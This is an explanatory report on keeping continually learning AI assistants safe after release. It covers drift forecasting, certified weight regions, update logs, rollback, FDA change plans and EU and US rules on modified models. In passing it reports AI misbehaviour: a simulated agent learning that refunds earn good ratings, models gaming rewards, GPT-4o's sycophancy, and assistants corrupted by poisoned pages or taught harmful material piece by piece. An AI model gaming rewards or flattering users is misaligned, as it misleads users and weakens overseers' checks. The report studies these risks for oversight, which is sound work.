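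This plan suits the million assistants better than re-testing does, because the company would run the compute-heavy sandbox only once and a lightweight monitor on every assistant. But if the company simulated 3,000 users and none of their assistants turned out badly, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000, which would allow up to 1,000 bad assistants among a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million simulated users, three times the number of real ones. The calculation also assumes that simulated users behave like real ones. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation used real conversations and had to forecast only a frozen model's next reply, yet some of its forecasts were far off.

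### Small differences and several end states

A forecast works only if similar assistants with similar experiences develop in similar ways. If their development is chaotic, they don't, because small differences grow exponentially. Suppose the gap between an assistant's real and forecast behaviour doubles every ten sessions. Measuring its starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about 100 sessions, since ten doublings multiply the gap by 1,024. Randomness in a model's answers doesn't remove this problem, and weather forecasters face it even though they understand the equations well.

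A system may also have several attractors, which are end states that draw in nearby trajectories. A Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns, settles on one of them depending on where it starts. Runs that start near one pattern provide no information about the others. An assistant with memory could behave similarly, since its notes influence what it retrieves, which in turn influences the notes it writes next. The simulated customer-service agent that behaved safely until it concluded that refunds earn good ratings may have been a small example.

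Sandbox runs can demonstrate chaos, if two of them diverge, or a bad attractor, if one ends badly, but no number of good runs can rule out either. An attacker can also search for inputs that the sandbox tests didn't cover.

How much of this applies to language models is unknown. The argument that they are chaotic rests mainly on analogy with other large, nonlinear systems, which can be chaotic. But forecasting a model's profile doesn't require predicting every detail of its behavior. A refusal rate averaged over thousands of requests may be steady even if individual answers are not, just as people in London can predict that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on a given day.

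Pacchiardi and colleagues think this should be tested by experiment, as should the objection that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both problems. They also suggest designing systems to be predictable. Under a "contractive" update rule, the same experience brings two slightly different assistants closer together. If each update shrank the gap between them by 10%, less than 1% of it would remain after 50 updates. Their eventual behavior would be predictable but not necessarily good, since a contractive rule could lead every assistant to flatter its user. Another suggestion is to stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable. This would be a step limit based on predictability instead of capability.

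The more practical objection is that existing safeguards, such as filters on a model's output, are enough. The paper replies that a system may acquire abilities that its filters will miss or catch too late. This argument is convincing for new abilities but less so for existing dangers. A fixed filter that recognises malware would still recognise it if the assistant stopped refusing to write it. Chan lists such filters among the methods that might still work under continual learning, though they probably aren't sufficient by themselves. Another is metamorphic testing, which checks that answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change.

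Other critics would test the system after every step, as researchers do in traditional online learning. That works for one system learning a short list of well-defined tasks, but not for a general assistant that learns separately for each user. Another objection is that developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to find out what the models could become. According to the paper, this practice ignores the experiences that a deployed system will have. That is true, though a sandbox is largely a longer and more realistic version of the same exercise.

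### A certified region of weights

A developer could restrict how updates change a model instead of forecasting their effects. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a region of weight settings within which a chosen property is guaranteed to hold, and keeps the weights inside that region through every later update.

The developer starts with a specification, which requires a score to stay within a limit on average. In the experiments, accuracy on an earlier task must not fall below a set level. The method then looks for a connected region around the current weights in which every setting of the weights meets the specification. The current weights alone would qualify but would allow no learning, so the method tries to make the region as large as possible. Because searching over arbitrary shapes is intractable, it uses a box, in which each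 weight has its own lower and upper limit.

The method calculates the range of outputs that the models in a box could produce, because a box contains infinitely many models and they can't all be tested. Suppose a tiny classifier multiplies two inputs, 1 and 2, by the weights 2 and −0.5, adds the results, and labels a comment hateful if the total is positive. Here the total is 1. If each weight may move by up to 0.1, the total stays between 0.7 and 1.3, so the label can't change. If each may move by up to 0.5, the total can be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5, and the label is no longer guaranteed. In a network with several layers, the range from each layer becomes the input to the next. Repeating this for many test examples gives a minimum accuracy for every model in the box.

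An optimiser then enlarges the box, with a penalty whenever the worst case breaks the specification. This kind of optimiser can't handle accuracy directly because accuracy changes in jumps, so the method uses a smooth substitute during the search and then checks the finished box against real accuracy. The developer must also allow for the limited size of the test set. With 10,000 examples, a guarantee at 95% confidence needs a margin of about 1.2 percentage points.

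After that, the developer can train the model in any way. If an update moves a weight outside its limits, the method sets it back to the nearest limit. The guarantee holds for any training data, even malicious data. It also holds for any number of updates because the weight limits stay fixed, whereas PPO's clipping and similar limits start afresh from each new version.

To protect several tasks, the developer computes a box of allowed weights for each task and keeps only the overlap. This overlap can become too small for the model to learn anything new. Keeping some old data helps because the developer can then compute a new box around the latest weights that still protects the earlier tasks.

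Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits, which a small network learned two at a time. In the hardest version, which required telling apart all the digits seen so far, the method was competitive with standard ways of preventing forgetting and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. For a standard photograph-recognition task, they trained a larger network on the first pair of objects and then updated only its final part. They also built hate-speech classifiers on top of five companies' embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. They trained one layer on comments from one dataset, then updated it on five other datasets. The method certified a useful minimum accuracy on the original comments, though accuracy on the new ones was sometimes slightly lower as a result.

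The guarantee can greatly limit what the model learns next. In one experiment with two pairs of digits, the plain box left so little room that accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. Freezing the weights that mattered most to the first pair raised this to 39% at best. Accuracy reached 73% when the researchers used some of the second pair's data in the search, so that the box left room where the network would need it, though results varied widely between runs. A company can't preview everything that a million people will teach their assistants in this way. Computing time is a smaller concern, since training on two tasks took 43 seconds instead of 16.

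For a company with a million assistants, this is the most attractive proposal because one box computed for the shared starting weights would cover every copy, so the company would never need to test an individual assistant for the certified property. But the box would not restrict what an assistant writes in its notes, which can weaken refusals even when the weights don't change.

The method is also far from working on a frontier model. The calculated ranges grow looser with each layer, so the early layers of a deep network can end up effectively frozen. The researchers certified only one network from end to end, the small digit classifier. They describe their results as the first evidence that such guarantees can work in real systems based on language models, which is generous because the language models themselves never changed.

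Safety is also harder to specify than accuracy. To certify that a model refuses dangerous requests, a developer would need a representative set of those requests and a mathematical test of whether a free-form answer is harmful. A guarantee about the model's average behavior would still allow rare failures, and one based on old requests would not cover a dangerous skill the model learned later.

*MMLA* (2026) proposes a design for systems that learn through memory. It bounds their cumulative drift by applying Pinsker's inequality to each update and adding up the results. This bound holds only for a given history of interactions and does not automatically cover other histories or the system's use of tools. The paper also proves that no update that changes behaviour can be an improvement for every purpose, because making some answers more likely makes others less likely, and for some purposes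 those were the better answers. No learning rate can therefore be universally safe, and a developer has to decide which harms to guard against.

### Drift bounds and update logs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's drift bounds, described earlier, would cap cumulative drift and automatically trigger a new evaluation when a model exceeded them. The first difficulty in applying them to a million private models would be measuring each model's drift.

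*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports how large a change could still be hidden when its tests detect none. In a simple version of this calculation, an assistant that refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. Testing each of a million assistants this well would take 300 million answers. Testing a random 10,000 of them would take three million, which is feasible and would give a good estimate of the average failure rate, but it would reveal very little about any particular assistant among the other 990,000.

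An automatic trigger would also produce false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 5% of unchanged assistants, it will flag 50,000 of them in the first round. The company could make the test stricter, so that it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, but it would then miss more real drift. The company also couldn't fully evaluate every assistant that exceeded the bound, so it would probably roll them back instead.

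*RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set, which makes it harder for a system to pass by learning the questions. Its drift statistic records only the type of outcome, however. If an assistant still answers a medical question but gives worse advice after an update, the statistic shows zero drift, so detecting the change requires grading the content as well.

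An update log records what a system learned and from which interactions. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) argues that developers should keep versions of both memories and checkpoints, evaluate behaviour after updates, and be able to trace a harmful decision to the document, memory entry or model update that preceded it. If a poisoned web page corrupted one assistant, a good log would let the company find every other assistant that had read the page. However, the log does not limit drift, and it would contain intimate details about a million people.

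Logs also show more of what an agent learned when it keeps notes than when its weights change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* observes that a filter can inspect what an agent retained if the agent stores it as text. When the weights change, the developer can record the data the model learned from but can't easily tell what it learned.

### Stable parts and rollback

The Oxford essay also suggests dividing the system into a stable part, which would hold its safety behaviour, and a part that learns. Chan similarly asks whether existing continual-learning methods could protect a core of unchanging beliefs. A stable part would suit the imagined product well, because evaluators could test it once for everybody. But ordinary training stores safety and capability in the same weights, so there is no ready-made part to protect.

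Even a truly stable part could fail if the internal representations it reads changed, as happened to the toxicity filter in Sahoo and colleagues' noise experiment. A separate filter that reads only the finished text would avoid this problem, but it would do little about an assistant whose notes had made it too eager to act, since each sentence it wrote might look harmless.

Developers could instead check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still intact. The Oxford essay suggests that such checks might eventually run on every batch of updates and catch damage before it showed in behaviour, but says the tools are not yet mature. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, is a step towards such checks. It locates the internal direction associated with refusal, applies a repair, and scores the model again before deployment. It uses the same tests to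 measure the damage and to confirm the repair, so a developer would need other tests to tell whether the fault was gone or only hidden.

When prevention fails, the company can restore an earlier version. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose circuit-breakers that pause learning or roll it back when a monitor can no longer predict the system. Storage should not be an obstacle, because saving the private weights of a million assistants every day for a month, at 100 megabytes per copy, would take about three petabytes, which a large company could manage.

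Knowing how far to roll back is harder. An assistant may have started to drift weeks before anyone noticed, and restoring it to an earlier point would erase everything useful it had learned since. Replaying the log to recover those lessons might also bring back the harmful one. Restoring only the weights would leave the assistant's notes in place, and it could relearn the fault from them. Qiu therefore wants separate, auditable records of memory rollback and weight rollback. Neither kind of rollback would undo a payment the assistant had already made.

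### Safety training loses its place as the last step

Developers currently do much of their safety training near the end and then freeze the weights, so safety training is the last thing to shape the model's behavior. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it, because deployment becomes another phase of training, in which the model learns whatever behavior is rewarded on the job.

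The post compares this to how people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and how people who sell for a living often become better at manipulation. The comparison is only an illustration, but the experiments in which models learned to game their rewards make the argument plausible.

Safeguards applied before release would also weaken. Developers sometimes remove dangerous information from pretraining data, but an agent that keeps learning could pick it up later. A malicious user could also teach the agent harmful material one piece at a time. This would be harder to detect than a harmful dataset sent to a fine-tuning service, because the service can scan the whole dataset at once.

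One remedy is to make safety training the last step of every daily update. The post imagines a protocol like Composer's, with a small amount of character training to reinforce the model's values before each redeployment. Chan objects that the reinforcement learning used for alignment is too large and expensive to repeat. Both could be right if a small amount of training each day is enough, but the post reports no test of that. The computation might be manageable even if each assistant had its own weights. If each needed one minute a day on one chip, a million assistants would keep about 700 chips running around the clock. It would be harder to check that the training had worked on each assistant.

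Developers could also withhold an update until a monitor has approved the output that the model would learn from. Continual learning could help with safety too, because a developer could quickly train away a fault discovered during deployment instead of waiting for the next model.

According to the post, updates are much safer if they are bounded, so that the agent can't move arbitrarily far from its tested checkpoint, and legible, so that people can read what it has learned. The post rates it somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the public. They might instead keep such agents internal and release snapshots as often as they could test them properly. Users would then have separate generations again, and a step limit could apply to the snapshots, but it would not constrain the more capable internal agent. However, competition from open models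 could push companies to release the riskier kind.

### How close this is

In January 2026, the Oxford essay described continual learning at scale in frontier models as "pretty far by AI timelines". *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that language models remain largely static because learning new tasks tends to damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers are working on methods to reduce forgetting, such as Google Research's *The sleep framework*. In May, the UK AI Security Institute report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) still treated weight updates between sessions as a future change that could undermine oversight.

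Samuel Knoche takes the opposite view in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, arguing that recent research may have brought learning through weight updates closer than most people assume. Chan also thinks forgetting is less of an obstacle than it was, because large models have more room for new knowledge and developers can mix in old training data. Composer shows that a company can update shared weights every few hours in a commercial product. Maintaining private weights for a million users would be a much larger undertaking, and there is little public evidence of anyone doing it.

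The disagreement is only about weights. Assistants that keep private notes can already come to behave differently for different users. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend starting trajectory tests on these products now. The tests would also show whether forecasts of an assistant's behaviour work at all, before the harder case of changing weights arrives.

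## Medical devices whose changes are approved in advance

US medical-device law already has a procedure for reviewing an AI system once and then letting it change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally authorise a device again before its maker introduces a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for makers who want to retrain their software often. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that the median review of an AI device authorised in 2024 took 162 days, long enough for more than 700 of Composer's five-hour training cycles. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the maker's planned changes along with the device, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one.

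The FDA proposed the idea in April 2019, in a discussion paper on software that learns. In December 2022, Congress wrote it into law as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that planned changes must be clearly defined and verifiable under joint principles that the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published in 2023. The FDA completed its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three-part plan.

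The FDA's December 2024 guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once it is authorised. According to the guidance, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the agency could seize it or seek an injunction.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker plans. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Typical changes include retraining on more data of the same kind to improve accuracy, supporting additional scanners, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device is already used for.

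The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the passing scores in advance and keeps the test data away from the model's developers. The maker must link each listed change to a specific test, and more comprehensive testing can justify a broader set of changes.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why changes need to be assessed together, since each one had looked beneficial by itself.

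### Changes that need a new submission

A plan can't change a device's intended use. The FDA illustrates other limits with hypothetical devices. A plan for software that analyses skin lesions might cover new smartphones with ordinary cameras, but the maker would need a new authorisation to use thermal cameras or to sell a version for patients instead of doctors. A listed change can also fall outside the plan. In one example, a maker retrains its ventilator software as planned but must apply again because it has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the protocol.

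In another example, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new authorisation to add this to the device's stated uses. The example doesn't cover a maker that releases the same model without mentioning the new ability.

### Automatic updates, local versions and labels

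A plan may include updates that software makes without human review, which the guidance also calls continuous learning. The FDA says only that it will consider such plans. It suggests that makers limit the range of automatic updates and advises them to consult the agency before applying.

Updates may also differ between hospitals or even between patients. The maker then has to explain in the plan which local conditions justify a local change, and the labelling should describe each site's version. This is the problem of the million personal assistants on a smaller scale, but a maker with 50 hospital customers could test all 50 versions.

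The label should state that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how people use it. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. The FDA also recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and the scores required, without trade secrets. Outsiders can learn in advance what kinds of change to expect, whereas OpenAI's release notes describe changes to ChatGPT when they are released or afterwards.

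A slow decline in a device's performance is harder for outsiders to detect. *AEGIS*, an October 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation, because manufacturers don't have to report it as an event.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses lung scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider the result alongside other evidence. The FDA authorised the device in 2024 and cleared a change plan for it in a letter of 7 November 2025.

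The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, add training data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung-function results, as long as the device still uses the original scans. In the public summary attached to the letter, the FDA (2025) gives the minimum standard as "non-inferior absolute performance". "Non-inferior" means that the new version is not worse by more than an agreed margin, after allowing for chance.

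*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under this plan. The team included Imvaria's chief executive. Version 2 combines the original model with a second one that also uses age, sex and the amount of air a patient can forcibly breathe out. If any of these is missing, the device uses version 1.

The team ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. A panel of specialists had determined each patient's diagnosis, and surgical tissue supported it in 94.7% of cases. The protocol set the margin at 10 percentage points for both sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the device detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that the device does not flag).

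Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 cases with 26 false alarms, compared with 34 cases and 29 false alarms for version 1. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The improvement could easily be due to chance, but the plan required only that the new version not be meaningfully worse. Version 2 passed because even a loss of 1.2 points was well within the margin.

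The test data were the weakest part of the case. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and the FDA warned in its review of the original device, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, that the results might not hold for modern equipment. It required a further study after release. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but the results for version 2 then have the same limitations. If Imvaria kept using these 300 patients, its developers could also gradually learn what works on this particular group, a risk the guidance asks makers to address.

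The guidance says that if an update fails a test, the maker should record the failure and not introduce the change. The maker may run the test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. The guidance also includes a question about whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version if problems appear after release.

### Comparing with the original and with the latest version

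The FDA recommends that makers test each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. The original is the reference checkpoint for limiting cumulative drift, and comparison with the last modified version can catch a sudden fault.

Suppose that four successive updates to Fibresolve each lowered its sensitivity by five points, taking it from 41% to 21%. If the statistical uncertainty were about the same as in the version 2 test, each drop would fall within the 10-point margin, and all four updates would pass if Imvaria compared each version only with the one before. The second update would fail if Imvaria compared it with the original version instead.

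When version 2 was assessed, the original device was also the latest version. The two will differ for version 3, and the public documents leave some doubt about which one it will be compared with. The FDA summary of the plan refers to equivalence with "the prior version", but it also requires the statistical standards used for the original device. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tested version 2 against fixed thresholds of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

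A fixed threshold limits the total loss whichever version the maker uses for comparison. A version would have to detect about 33 of the 83 cases to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that its sensitivity exceeds 30%. Version 1 detected 34, so if Imvaria applies this test to every update, sensitivity has almost no room to decline. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that methods without a fixed threshold, which control a model's errors only relative to other versions, can allow arbitrarily poor performance because the other versions may be poor too.

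Section 515C also fixes which version of a device serves as the reference for another company's new device. Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A changed version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

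### Few plans, and little sign of continuous learning

Almarie and colleagues report that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had change plans. More than half of these were in radiology. The share is probably lower among all authorised AI devices, because many were authorised before the law was passed. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* counts 1,430 authorisations of AI devices by the end of 2025.

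Before the guidance, makers rarely retrained a device after it reached the market. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found only six authorised devices whose makers had done so. *AEGIS* reports that AI devices on the market are still generally "locked" (they don't learn in use), and that even a change within an authorised plan requires controlled validation. Fibresolve fits this pattern because version 2 is a separate model with its own number and test. So far, change plans have mainly made it quicker to release a new generation, and there is little evidence that any device uses a plan to learn continuously from its patients.

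### Why a chatbot is harder to plan for

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) presents change plans as the key regulatory mechanism for medical agents that keep learning after release. EU AI law already makes an exception for changes determined in advance, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a November 2026 paper on the EU, is more doubtful about such plans. It argues that a plan can cover only changes the maker foresees when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them.

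The objection is stronger for general-purpose models. OpenAI could have listed "add a reward based on users' ratings" as a planned change to GPT-4o, but it would not have listed sycophancy as a result. However, a plan also sets the tests in advance, and a required score on a sycophancy test might have stopped the update even though nobody had predicted the effect.

Choosing those tests is much harder for a chatbot than for Fibresolve, which has one task, two possible answers and a settled diagnosis for every test patient. A chatbot writes software, discusses illnesses and comforts people, often with no agreed correct answer. Developers can still score some behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests, but a plan built on those scores would protect only the behaviour they measure.

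The limit on intended use doesn't transfer well either. If a general-purpose model is intended to help with almost anything, hardly any change falls outside that use. A regulator could instead require a new review for every new skill, but then most substantial updates would need one. If only advertised skills counted, as in the example of the hospital monitor, a developer could avoid a review by not advertising that its model had become better at hacking.

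Margins that suit a diagnostic aid may also be far too loose for dangerous behaviour. Fibresolve misses more than half of the cases in the full test, and the FDA accepted this partly because specialists make the final diagnosis. A 10-point drop in a chatbot's refusal rate on dangerous requests, from 99% to 89%, would mean it answered eleven times as many of them. Chatbot users, unlike patients having a lung scan, also look for ways around refusals, so a test set can become outdated even when the model stays the same.

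The approach would work better for a product with a narrower use, such as Composer. Cursor could set limits on its automatic updates, add requests for malware to its test suites, and compare every checkpoint with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. The extra comparison would take little extra work, because Cursor would need to measure the reference's scores only once for each set of tests. Someone outside the company would still have to judge beforehand whether the tests and passing scores were good enough, as the FDA does for medical devices.

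## How EU and US law decide when a changed model is a new one

EU law also allows changes to be approved in advance, though more loosely than the FDA does. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Before selling such a system, its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must check it against those requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in this assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), such a change requires a new assessment.

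The same article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, covering changes "pre-determined by the provider" at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool documents that it will learn from recruiters' choices and that its accuracy will stay between 85% and 95%. A fall from 94% to 86% is then a planned change, however many updates it takes. A fall to 80% is outside the plan, and the maker must reassess the tool if it no longer complies. The documented range limits cumulative drift because it stays fixed while the tool changes. The FDA reviews a change plan itself, whereas in the EU the makers of most high-risk software outside regulated products carry out their own assessments.

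When a system keeps learning, its biased outputs can influence what it learns next. Article 15 also requires providers to design such systems to eliminate the risk of these feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, if recruiters interview only the people whom a hiring tool ranks highly, the tool never learns how the others would have performed, and its early mistakes can become permanent.

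None of this has much practical effect yet. The definition of substantial modification has applied since February 2025, but the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, including the duty on feedback loops, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Until then Article 43(4) has little effect, because a conformity assessment tests a system against the postponed requirements.

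### One pretraining run, one model

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They don't use the definition of substantial modification. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and it remains the same model whatever its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

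By this test, all versions of GPT-4o were one model, provided that OpenAI did not start again with a new pretraining run. Two products with different names could also be one model. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, so they may share a pretraining run. If they do, the large gain in capability between them occurred within a single model.

That is less lenient than it sounds, because the provider's duties last as long as the model does. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model carries "systemic risk", keep assessing and reducing that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), counting all training so far. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and this extra time appears to cover updated versions of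 those models too.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

A different test applies when another company changes the model. The guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of a legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other.

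Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a software company fine-tunes it with 4 × 10²⁴. The modification is about 13% of the original, well below the one-third threshold, so the software company does not become a provider. But if the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, its threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same modification exceeds it. The company can therefore acquire a provider's legal duties because the original developer kept the figure secret.

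If the software company made three such modifications over a year, together they would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40% of the original, which is above the one-third threshold. The guidelines apply the test to "the modification", in the singular, and include no rule for a series, so it is unclear whether to add them together. Adding them is the more sensible reading, since a company could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting one large modification into several small ones. The Commission also calls the threshold an "indicative criterion", which leaves it free to look at the overall change. If it instead compared each modification with the version just before it, the modifications would never be added together, and the amount of compute each was measured against would grow every time.

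The threshold is a poor indicator of how dangerous a modification is. In the fine-tuning experiments, ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of a model's refusals. The threshold is meant to decide who has a provider's duties, and the Commission expected few modifiers to meet it at first. Someone who makes a small but harmful modification does not become a provider, and these rules then require nobody to evaluate the result. A modifier that meets the threshold usually has to document only its own changes, but it takes on the full set of duties if the model carries systemic risk.

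### What triggers a new assessment under the Code of Practice

The Commission's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, describes how a developer can meet its duties. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed. The safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, is the closest thing in EU law to a set of triggers for re-evaluating a model.

Throughout a model's life, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose and justify. They can base these points on, for example, time, training compute, stage of development or the tools available to the model. A worrying result calls for a deeper assessment. A full assessment is due before the model goes on the market and again when there are reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting its risks no longer holds.

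The code's examples of such grounds include a material change in capability through further training, additional tools or more computing power during use. Other examples are new uses, serious incidents and the discovery that earlier tests were inaccurate. This list is broader than Anthropic's old compute trigger, whose definition left out most gains from tools. If the developer makes the change on purpose, then before users get the changed model, it must finish the new assessment and update its Model Report, the safety document it sends to the EU's AI Office.

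In principle, small updates add up under this rule, because the developer compares the current model with the justification in its last report, not with last week's version. But someone has to notice when 50 harmless-looking updates have together weakened that justification, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is "material".

A maximum interval limits how long such a change can go unreported. A signatory must send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if a more capable model will replace the current one within a month, or if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and access it has) have not changed since the last report. A shift like the sycophancy of April 2025 would not qualify for the second exemption because it changed the model's propensities, but it would qualify for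 the looser exemption in OpenAI's own governance framework.

The code also reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, so the permitted step in measured capability is close to zero. If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need the independent outside evaluators that the code otherwise calls for and can skip the six-monthly update. The reference is usually a model that has completed a full assessment, so a developer can't easily build a chain in which each model is compared only with the one before.

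Outsiders benefit less, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and the public can expect summaries at most.

### "Substantially modified" in state law

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should be made to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is based on this idea. It applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

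The act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The company therefore writes and applies the test, though the public can at least read it and compare it with the company's conduct. The public could not do as much with the word "routinely" in Anthropic's old policy.

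New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They have largely the same reporting duty, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a summer 2026 comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, but differ in who can overrule the developer. New York's act lets the state make rules, which could define "substantial". Illinois will require independent audits of large developers. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own test, but a company that followed a weak test would probably pass.

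Small updates add up when California decides whether a model is covered at all. The 10²⁶ operations include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 10²³ on an update each week, the model reaches 10²⁶ after 50 updates and becomes a frontier model when it passes that total with the 51st. There is no second threshold. The developer then judges whether each new version is "substantially modified", but the act doesn't specify which earlier version to compare it with. If the developer compares each version with the previous week's, a report might never become due.

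California also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test. Because the compute count includes the original training run, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model ends up with a model over the threshold. The company is a frontier developer if light fine-tuning counts as having "trained" a frontier model, but the act leaves that unclear.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition

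Congress has not passed a federal law on frontier models, but several proposals would set their own tests. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies the state laws' duty to report on a model that is new or has had a substantial modification. Unlike California's act, it defines "substantial modification", as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature.

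All three examples concern what people can do with a model, not what the model has learned. A developer that retrained its model every week without adding a feature could argue that nothing about its deployment had changed. On this reading, the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic might not have needed a report. The definition is also partly circular, because the developer wants to know whether an assessment is necessary, and a change counts only if it makes one necessary.

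The bill also uses "substantial modification" in its compute count. Like California's law, it counts later training towards the 10²⁶ operations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the total as the original run plus "any subsequent substantial modification". But releasing a model's weights, which the bill gives as an example of a substantial modification, uses no training compute. California's law avoids this confusion by using "material" for the compute count and "substantially" for the reporting duty.

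Under the July bill, several parties would share the decision about what counts as substantial. Each large developer would describe its own method, as in California. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue criteria, which could fix some of these faults. The July bill required such rules, whereas an earlier draft by the same two sponsors only authorised them, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

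The strongest provision for continuously updated models would require the largest developers to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. It would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The organisation would assess the company's safety measures and report at least every six months. It would also have seven days to tell the government and the company if new information, emerging capabilities or material changes to a model convinced it that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. This provision doesn't use the word "substantial", but the Under Secretary could separately order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a substantial modification.

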